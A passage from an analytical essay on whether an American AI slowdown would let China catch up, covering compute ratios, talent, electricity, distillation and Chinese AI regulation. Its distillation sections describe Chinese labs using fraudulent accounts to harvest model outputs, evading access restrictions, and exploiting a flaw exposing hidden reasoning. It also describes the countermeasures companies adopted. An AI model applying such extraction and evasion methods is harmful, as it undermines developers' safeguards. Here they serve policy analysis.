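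Scott Alexander's essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, says that smuggling at its usual rate would cut the 31 to ten. That ten covers only a single year's gains, so it does not confirm the institute's ten-to-one figure for all the compute each country can use. Alexander also gives ten to one for the total, but says that this part of the essay rests mostly on personal conversations. The institute based its total on work it had not yet published. The Foreign Affairs estimate is that American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms ten per cent, which implies a ratio of about seven to one.

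People often quote the 16 to one ratio, as 80,000 Hours does, as if it covered all the compute in both countries. It can be higher than the national ratio if China spreads its chips over more companies or uses more of them for other work. The gap between individual companies can be even larger. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

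### How a compute ratio becomes months

The Institute for Progress converts 16 to one into a lead of about 13 months, ChinaTalk reports, using the past relationship between compute and ability. Each further step in ability takes a multiple of the compute, so the conversion works in doublings. Sixteen is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is 3.25 months for each. For a ratio of R to one, the lead in months is

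L = 3.25 × log₂ R

Each halving of the ratio therefore shortens the lead by 3.25 months. A ratio of eight to one gives a lead of 9.75 months, and four to one gives 6.5 months.

Alexander estimates that a ten-to-one advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years, while the formula gives just under 11 months. The difference probably comes from how each accounts for improvements in software. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown by an average factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that pace a tenfold increase takes about 19 months, which is in the middle of Alexander's range. But this calculation leaves out improvements in training methods. A Chinese laboratory with a tenth of the compute would have the methods discovered during those 19 months, at least those that had spread, and would get more from the same chips than American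 laboratories did 19 months ago.

At the same growth rate, a sixteenfold increase takes 23 months. The institute's figure of 13 months would be right if growing compute accounted for a little over half of American progress and software available to both countries accounted for the rest. If Chinese developers could no longer keep up with American software, the lead would be longer than the formula implies.

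Using the formula for a forecast also assumes that each doubling of compute will keep producing as much progress as it has in the past, and that both sides use their compute equally well. The second assumption can fail for individual models. Epoch estimated that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the computation of OpenAI's o1, yet R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks. The figure for o1 is partly guesswork. The measured gap between the countries is also only about half of 13 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, but the conversion may also overstate the gap.

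The formula's estimate is not very sensitive to errors in the data. If smuggling and hidden rental meant that Chinese laboratories had twice the compute anyone had counted, the ratio would fall from 16 to eight and the lead would shrink by about three months. That is a serious error for a lead of this size, but it would not erase the lead. The formula also implies that enforcement would have a limited effect. If China lost all the compute it rents, a national ratio of ten to one would rise to about 13 to one, which would add little more than a month to the lead. The effect would be larger if companies use the rented chips mainly to train their best models, as Moonshot seems to have done with Kimi K3.

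A lead in chips can also matter when models are equally good, because a country with more chips can run more copies of the same model for more people. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the American advantage in total compute would still matter for the economy and for technological leadership. On Epoch's index, Chinese models did not match American ones that year.

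### Talent, electricity and data

Qian examines several claims that China can make up for its missing chips with other strengths, and asks whether each would matter for pacing.

According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at a leading conference, are of Chinese origin. Some prominent researchers have returned from the United States, including the head of Moonshot and Tencent's chief AI scientist. Qian answers that these returnees are selected examples. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories also pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Epoch found a smaller pay gap for junior researchers, who earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic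 as at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs.

The 87 per cent figure covers only people who had already moved, not researchers who never left China. 80,000 Hours says that more and more of the top researchers who studied in China are staying there to work. Qian thinks any change in the flow of researchers would be too slow to matter during a period of pacing. That argument is persuasive for a delay of months but less so for one of many years.

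Good researchers could also reduce the need for chips by finding more efficient methods. Chan told a House committee on China in written testimony that efficiency is much more central to research in Chinese laboratories than in American ones, largely out of necessity. For example, one of Moonshot's models stores each of its numbers in four bits, which makes it cheaper to run. Epoch accepts that scarcity can encourage riskier and more original work, but thinks laboratories with more chips are more likely to find the big improvements, because testing ideas takes compute. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and some of these advances are more useful to laboratories with more compute. American laboratories can also copy efficient Chinese methods, especially when the models are open.

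Electricity is China's clearest advantage. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, and in 2025 it added over 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, according to the Institute for Progress. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that extra power can't replace missing chips or memory. But the extra power does let Chinese companies run less efficient chips cheaply.

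The counter-argument is that electricity could limit American computing power. New transmission lines take about ten years to plan, permit and build, and the Institute for Progress says opponents blocked or delayed dozens of data centre projects in early 2026. If American companies can't power all the chips they buy, their advantage is smaller than the chip ratios suggest. China would gain most from its electricity once it had more chips to run, so its two problems are more connected than Qian's answer suggests.

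Qian disputes the common claim that state surveillance and a closed domestic internet give China data that American companies can't get. Qian says laboratories in both countries train on largely the same web pages, which are mostly Western and only about 1.1 per cent of which are in Chinese. Progress increasingly depends on post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model particular skills. By one estimate, post-training would take 55 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from five per cent in early 2024. It needs specialised data, and the Chinese industry that supplies such data is young.

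This argument is stronger for start-ups than for large companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* notes that labs at China's big technology companies can train on data from their parent companies' other businesses, much as Google can use YouTube. That data could narrow the gap in some skills, but the companies would still need chips to train on it.

The post on H200 sales treats China as equal to the United States in data and algorithms and ahead in electricity, a more generous view than Qian's, but still calls chips "the crucial missing piece". Anthropic also says, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, that compute, not talent, limits Chinese laboratories, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding its rivals back. Feith notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint. Their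 statements are stronger evidence, because admitting a lack of computing power rarely helps a company win customers.

### How long the shortage could last

Epoch thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is uncertain about later years. The AI Futures Project expects SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. Alexander expects the shortage to end in the 2030s and says that China itself expects to need about ten years. These are at most informed guesses, but all three sources expect that Chinese factories will not end the shortage soon.

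American policy could change it much faster. In 2025 the White House reversed a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It then declined to allow sales of the B30A, a version of a newer chip made for the Chinese market, but in December it approved the older-generation H200. In November 2026 it restricted rental. Rush Doshi, a former China director at the National Security Council, wrote on X that the rental rule was a response to the scandal over which Huang had just resigned from Nvidia. If he is right, the most important recent tightening resulted more from the timing of that scandal than from a settled strategy.

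Adamson and colleagues calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China during 2026 without B30A sales to China, but less than four times as much if those sales were allowed. In their most extreme case, in which other American companies also sold similar chips, China would gain slightly more compute than the United States. One year of such sales would not undo the existing American advantage, but several years would erode it. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would instead tighten controls by extending the ban on chipmaking machines to deep ultraviolet immersion equipment across all of China.

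The length of a slowdown therefore matters as much as its form. A six-month testing delay would end long before Chinese chipmakers could catch up under any of these forecasts, but a ten-year pause might not. A long pause could also weaken one practical argument against selling chips to China, that American customers want every chip Nvidia can supply. Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet demand in 2026 or 2027. If American laboratories stopped expanding, Nvidia could have chips to spare and a stronger reason to ask Washington to let it sell them to China.

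## Evidence that Chinese developers follow American ones

The Institute for Progress estimates that the American advantage in compute should put Chinese laboratories about 13 months behind, roughly twice the measured gap. The usual explanation for the smaller gap is fast following, which means staying close behind a leader by using what it has already shown to work. Chinese developers can distil American models, read American research, buy the same training data later and more cheaply, hire people from American laboratories, or steal. There is far more evidence of distillation than of the other methods, though most of it comes from the American companies that complain about distillation.

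### What American companies have disclosed

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using answers from its Claude models to improve their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them and concentrated on programming tasks that a model carries out on its own, according to ChinaTalk.

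The same month, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, Just Security reported. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave much larger counts. The figure for Zhipu comes from Infobae's summary of that disclosure, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

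| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June and July |

Anthropic says that Alibaba collected Claude's step-by-step reasoning, mainly on software engineering and other long tasks, and used it to train three versions of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept answers for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and study new model designs, so it relied on Claude for part of its research as well as for distillation.

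Anthropic competes with these companies, and Fortune (2026) reported that it linked the February campaigns to export controls and urged "rapid, coordinated action". Outsiders cannot check its counts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reported an earlier letter to senators that put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges from April to June. The September disclosure put it at 151 million over an overlapping period, and the increase could reflect new traffic, better detection or both.

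The US government has made the same accusation. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' records, so their statement is not fully independent confirmation.

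Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, had already accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Beijing replied at the end of July by denouncing American "hegemony" in AI and accusing American companies of copying Chinese models, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that few Chinese researchers think training on American models is wrong, because American laboratories built their own systems on freely obtained internet data. Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. These replies concern whether distillation is fair and don't settle whether it happened.

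Some of the evidence comes from people with no stake in the American companies. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread.

A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested Chinese models for signs of foreign origin. According to *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can pick up another model's name from the many chatbot answers posted on the web.

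### What the counts say about the benefit

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Split equally among the three companies, that would be 50 to 133 billion tokens each, or eight to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1. That is a large amount of data for this stage of training, though CNAS overstates the difference when it makes the same comparison and says each company's share would be larger by orders of magnitude.

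The companies also made an effort to get answers from the newest models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. CNAS argues that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into something that did not benefit them. This is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it is little evidence of how much.

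The amount of data a company collected is a poor guide to the strength of its models. Moonshot collected less than a sixth as many exchanges as Alibaba, yet Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations judged that its Kimi K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model. Zhipu collected about a fortieth as many as Alibaba, and much of that came too late for GLM-5.2, released in June. These totals cover only the traffic Anthropic detected, and either company could have collected more from other American developers. Even so, they suggest that how a laboratory uses the data matters at least as much as how much it has.

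### Research, data, staff and theft

Some of what Chinese laboratories learn from American ones is public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months, some with several times less computation, according to Epoch AI. Just knowing that an approach works helps rivals decide where to put their effort.

Copying a published idea takes time. Epoch notes that a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders moved further ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would need fewer experiments if they could simply copy finished American methods.

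Chinese laboratories may also follow American ones by buying the same training data after its price falls. ChinaTalk says that American laboratories pay high prices for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model practises and is scored. Suppliers often sell the same products more widely, and far more cheaply, a few months later. Chinese laboratories would have good reason to buy them because China's own data industry is young, but ChinaTalk gives no figures for what they actually buy.

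Toner (2026) pointed out in April, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, that useful research secrets can be as short as a sentence and that researchers carry them from one employer to the next. Researchers who have returned to China, such as Moonshot's head, show that knowledge can reach Chinese developers this way, but most Chinese researchers at American institutions stay there, which limits how much gets through.

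Toner also listed known thefts. In 2023 an attacker stole details of how OpenAI develops its technology from the company's internal messages. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of stealing large amounts of information from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. Shortly before Toner testified, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. Toner did not link the OpenAI or Mercor attacks to China. None of the three cases involved a model's weights, the file of numbers that would give a thief the whole model. A theft of weights might well stay secret, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

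Toner, who co-wrote the 2023 essay with the slipstream comparison, told the senators that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason that Chinese companies could follow so closely. She thought several other factors were at least as important, and warned against making policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come only from theft. In the same month, Chan told the House committee on China that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. After they testified, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, more than nine times the total for all three companies in February. That increase makes it more likely that Chinese companies find distillation valuable, but it does not refute Toner's point about the other factors.

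### What experiments have measured

The clearest experiments come from DeepSeek. The company used answers from R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, then compared them with R1 itself. Epoch reports these scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (advanced science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
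| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the numbers a model uses for each token, and their count is a rough measure of how much computation it does. Even the smallest distilled model did well on MATH, but the scores on the other two tests fell steeply as the models got smaller. Hindustan Times cites results in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

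Epoch estimated how much compute distillation saved compared with reaching the same scores through pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. The saving was several-fold on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Because the gain varies so much between tests, it can't be read as a general improvement in ability.

Other evidence covers a wider range of tests but is less direct. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it can account for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch tentatively concludes from this and similar cases that distillation can make compute several times more effective, but probably not ten times. It adds that a laboratory still needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, because models learn much of their reasoning by trial and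 error.

Applying these results to the leading Chinese models is a large extrapolation. DeepSeek's experiment used a Chinese teacher and smaller students, so it measured how few resources a small model needs to approach an existing larger one. It did not measure how much Claude's answers add to a model like Kimi K3, which is already close to the frontier. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but its September disclosure gives no figures for those gains.

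CNAS says that training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, would show how much distillation helped. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has. Comparing what Chinese and American models are good at is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas such as programming, where the companies collected many of their exchanges, but Chinese developers may also have put their limited resources into programming because it sells.

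### Where the estimate of 6.5 months comes from

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that the American compute advantage should produce a 13-month lead over China, but that distillation reduces this lead by about 6.5 months. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, distillation helps Chinese laboratories as much as having four times the chips would. Laboratories with a sixteenth of the American compute would therefore perform as if they had a quarter.

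Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, the same gap the institute reportedly took from Epoch's index. The match is good evidence for the estimate only if the institute estimated distillation's effect without using the measured gap. If it subtracted the gap from 13 months and attributed the rest to distillation, the figures had to match.

According to ChinaTalk, the institute calibrated its estimate on the little direct evidence available, such as the R1 experiments, so the estimate is not just the part of the gap left over after other factors. But the results of those experiments vary too much to single out 6.5 months. By the institute's conversion, a threefold gain in efficiency equals about five months, a tenfold gain about 11, and a hundredfold gain, which the result on MATH would allow, about 22. Anyone choosing from that range would be tempted to pick a value that reproduced the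 known gap. Epoch's guess of a several-fold gain gives the estimate some support, but that guess is partly based on the same experiments.

If the measured gap did influence the estimate, the figure for distillation may be partly due to other factors. Chinese laboratories might use their chips more efficiently than American ones, or have more chips than anyone has counted, and the calculation would count the effects of both as distillation.

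The size of the gap is also uncertain. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's average of seven to allow for unreleased American models. If the true gap is nine months and compute alone predicts 13, following accounts for only four months, equivalent to having a little more than twice the chips. But ChinaTalk suspects that following as a whole is worth slightly more than 6.5 months, because it includes bought data, theft and borrowed ideas. Added to a nine-month gap, that implies China would be more than 15 months behind without following, well over the 13 that compute predicts.

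Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. This is close to the institute's result. Anthropic says that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and the evasion of export controls. The lower end of that range fits the institute's figure, but Anthropic's estimate combines the effects of two policies. The evidence suggests that distillation is probably worth some months, but that the figure of 6.5 months is much less certain than it looks.

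### Copying and dependence

Chinese laboratories are known to copy American ones, but the slipstream argument depends on whether they could advance on their own. Copying does not prove that they couldn't, because distillation saves compute, and a company short of chips has good reason to use it even if its engineers could do the same work without it.

80,000 Hours claims that China could not keep up without American help. If the institute's estimate is right, ending distillation would leave Chinese laboratories about 13 months behind instead of about 6.5, but they would continue to improve as their compute grew. The estimate therefore supports the claim that Chinese developers need American models to stay this close, but not the claim that they would stop advancing without them.

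Chinese laboratories have produced important methods of their own. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. It also developed group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question against each other instead of using a separate model to judge them. Chan said that American researchers recognise Chinese laboratories' papers as real innovations.

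American and other Western developers also learn from Chinese work. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, discusses Inkling, a Western laboratory's model that drew on Moonshot's Kimi. This was legal because Kimi is open, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit the equivalent use. Such borrowing makes it harder to describe Chinese developers as mere followers. ChinaTalk replies that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones.

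ByteDance provides the most direct evidence about a company trying to do without distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology blog LatePost, he said distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap with the leaders but make it "difficult to truly surpass" them. He also acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. That supports the view that distillation matters, though ByteDance's continued work on its models suggests that a rich Chinese company can go on without it. But Zhang did not say how much the decision had set ByteDance back, and he had an incentive to blame his own policy for any weakness in the models.

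Some researchers at Chinese laboratories think recursive self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will not have built. If they are right, distillation would keep Chinese developers close to American ones only until recursive self-improvement begins and a lead starts to compound.

### New safeguards as a test

American companies have begun to make distillation harder. If distillation helps Chinese developers as much as the Institute for Progress estimates, effective safeguards should widen the gap between American and Chinese models.

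The surest safeguard against distillation is not to release a model publicly. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not open to the public. Stronger defences on public models may also help. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to extract cyber abilities from Anthropic's Fable model, found it too well protected and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

These defences can hurt legitimate users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly altered the model's answers to requests that looked like distillation. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that researchers objected that this could distort their tests, and that Anthropic apologised. Anthropic now sends such requests to a weaker model and does so openly, but this openness may make the safeguard easier to probe.

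Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences further after the discovery in August of a flaw that gave Chinese companies access to their models' hidden reasoning. On several newer models, Anthropic lets only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, reuse it. Anthropic also charges for requests that it refuses, so failed attempts at distillation cost money. It says the new measures have cut the data collected by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent and may cost it five to seven per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under one per cent.

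Cutting the data by 99 per cent may reduce the benefit by less than that. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still be about 1.5 million. At Lambert's rate they would contain 14 to 38 billion tokens, several times the roughly four billion that Epoch says are enough to distil R1. The remaining answers would probably be less useful without the hidden reasoning, but ChinaTalk notes that the code a model writes and many of the steps it takes stay visible, so hiding the reasoning protects a model's mathematical skills better than its programming skills. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new measures.

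Any effect should also take time to appear. Chinese laboratories still have the data they collected earlier, and when one company has improved a model through distillation, the others can train on its outputs. New training runs also take months.

Estimates of the gap rose from about five months for Kimi K3 in July 2026 to as much as nine at the end of November, which is consistent with a widening gap. But the gap would have grown by that much anyway if no Chinese developer had improved on Kimi K3 in the meantime. Both the safeguards and the new limits on renting American chips could have contributed to such a delay.

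Comparing Chinese companies with each other would be a better test. The rental limits apply to ByteDance as well as its rivals, but the safeguards should mainly hurt companies that distil. If distillation has saved Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek several months, they should lose ground to ByteDance as well as to American laboratories.

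## Chinese AI rules and how they are applied

China's first national rules on algorithms had not yet taken effect when Eric Schmidt said in 2021 that regulation was not stopping things there. The country now has more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, calls them the most extensive and burdensome in the world.

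The implications of these rules for an American slowdown depend on whether they slow the training of new models or only the launch of finished ones.

### Algorithms and synthetic media

The first set of rules, which took effect in March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products a person sees online. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, offers an English text, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The rules bind any company that uses such algorithms to provide online information services in mainland China, and their definition already included algorithms that generate content.

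The rules are strictest for services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", official terms for those that could sway opinion or help people organise. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm, including their own assessment of it, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The filing is due within ten working days of the service starting, so it need not delay a launch. The CAC then has 30 working days to accept a complete filing.

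A company that breaks these rules usually gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). That fine is too small to change a large company's plans, but Chinese companies have stronger reasons to obey. In the same period, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and blocked the financial company Ant Group's share listing at the last minute, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

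The algorithm rules led platforms to add a way to switch off personalized recommendations, but other provisions, such as a duty to spread "positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the rules mattered more for later regulation, because they created the filing system that regulators adapted for chatbots and gave officials experience of dealing with AI companies.

Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, followed in January 2023. They require providers of online services that generate content with AI, including chatbots, to label what their systems produce and check users' real names. Some applications also need approval. Toner, Xiao and Ding noted in a 2023 essay that providers must also "dispel rumors" that people spread with their products, and feared that this would make companies answerable for any output that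 contradicted the Communist Party.

### The April 2023 draft and the final text

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by April 2023 the CAC had drafted rules for generative AI. Toner helped translate the draft, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). In July, regulators published a much softer final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August.

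| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the mainland public | Services to the mainland public only |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
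| Security assessment and filing | All public services, before launch | Services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months | Providers must act promptly and report it, with no fixed deadline for a lasting fix |
| Fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of its own, though fines under other laws still apply |

The change to the training data rule removed what the Carnegie Endowment calls an effectively impossible standard. Developers train language models on far more text than anyone could check for truth, and under the draft, one false web page could have put a company in breach. The final text requires companies to make an effort, so one that filters its data carefully can comply. Providers must still use data and models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using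 personal information, and explain their training data to regulators on request.

The final measures also exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing under these measures. The exemption may have been a smaller change from the draft than the English translation suggests. The draft's Chinese wording can also mean that it covered research only when it led to a public service, in which case the final text made an existing limit explicit. Toner, Xiao and Ding, however, took the draft to cover research and development as well as products.

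Chinese experts and companies had pushed hard for these changes. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested amendments during and around the comment period, which ended on 10 May, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. Baidu had begun letting invited users try its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft appeared, and lobbied quietly for similar changes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, signed the final measures second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and the order of signatures is a sign of influence in Chinese government.

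The final rules only partly bear out what the 2023 essay said about heavy burdens. The essay had warned that checking the truth of training data could be "a serious headache" for developers. The final rules largely dropped that duty but kept the duty to censor. Ding, who co-wrote the essay, expected this outcome. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published in June 2023, Ding said that Chinese regulators often soften their drafts and would probably soften this one, but that they would keep making companies responsible for political content.

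The revision is a bigger problem for an argument in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, which cited the draft as a sign that China does not put AI leadership above everything else. Within three months of publishing the draft, regulators had loosened the parts that most threatened AI development. They gave up some control when they thought China was behind, which is what people who fear a Chinese sprint would expect. The newsletter also cited the government's 2021 campaign against technology companies, which lost $1 trillion in market value. The campaign is better evidence that the government will accept economic losses to keep control, but it took place when officials thought Chinese AI was doing well.

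### How a chatbot reaches the public

A company that wants to offer a new chatbot in China first screens its training data. It then asks the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from inciting subversion of the state to age discrimination. According to Sheehan, the model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 per cent of them. Most of the detailed requirements come from technical standards written by a committee linked to the CAC.

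The company then has to file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Once the service is live, the company must display the model's name and filing number (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). A developer whose app only sends requests to a model that another company has already filed registers locally instead.

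The rules allow at most 30 working days, or about six weeks, for the algorithm filing once the documents are complete. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for permission to launch, and that others looked at the requirements and moved into industrial uses of AI. The final article on filing omits the draft's instruction to file before launch, but regulators have still made testing and registration a condition of release.

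Approvals have since sped up. The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 generative AI services that completed filing in 2023 and 238 in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025, for a total of 748. By the end of February 2026 the total was 796, with another 481 apps registered locally.

These numbers overstate how many Chinese developers train their own models. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* reported that 109 of the 201 models registered in the capital were adapted from already registered models. The totals also leave out applications that regulators refused and companies that never applied. But they do show that Ding was too pessimistic in expecting companies to avoid public chatbots and concentrate on business software, since hundreds of public services now exist.

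Censorship creates technical as well as administrative work for Chinese AI companies. Ding pointed out that training cannot reliably stop a model from discussing forbidden subjects, so the companies must also filter its answers, which he called a huge burden. A Chinese chief executive joked to Jenny Xiao, one of Ding's co-authors on the 2023 essay, that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. A filter that blocks answers about Tiananmen makes a chatbot less useful on politics and history, but it has no obvious effect on how well the model writes software or proves theorems.

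The government may also have become less nervous about chatbots. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials now see a chatbot's mistakes as less dangerous than a viral post, because each answer reaches only one person. It also thinks officials are more confident that companies can control their models' output.

### Labels, human-like services and enforcement

The rules adopted since 2025 deal with more than politics. In March 2025 regulators adopted labelling rules for companies that provide AI-generated content, which took effect that September. These companies must add a visible notice that the content is AI-generated and a hidden label in the file's metadata, so that software can identify it even when a viewer does not.

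China next regulated AI services that imitate human personality and conversation. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) described the CAC's plans for these rules in late 2025, and *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reports that they took effect in July 2026. The rules are part of a wider effort to limit psychological harm to users. Sheehan lists this effort, labelling and AI-related job losses as newer concerns of Chinese regulators. The 2023 measures had already required providers to keep children from becoming addicted to generative AI.

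Enforcement has grown too. In July 2026 the CAC announced that it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal content in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, Merits & Tree reported. The 14,000 products are about 11 times the number of services and apps that had completed filing or registration by February. Most were therefore probably small products that had never gone through either process, so the campaign is weak evidence of pressure on the leading laboratories.

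The state puts pressure on those laboratories in other ways. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, officials in its home province, Zhejiang, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed over their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. The authorities also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment describes these measures as a sign that the government increasingly treats AI as a national security matter. The measures could affect frontier research more directly than any rule on chatbots. Keeping staff at DeepSeek protects its know-how, but limits on travel make it harder for Chinese researchers to learn from American ones.

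### Control and growth

The Carnegie Endowment explains changes in Chinese AI policy as a cycle. Leaders loosen the rules to encourage growth when they think China is behind in AI and the economy is weak, and tighten control when they think the country is strong. The endowment divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
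| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on algorithms and deep synthesis, and a crackdown on technology companies |
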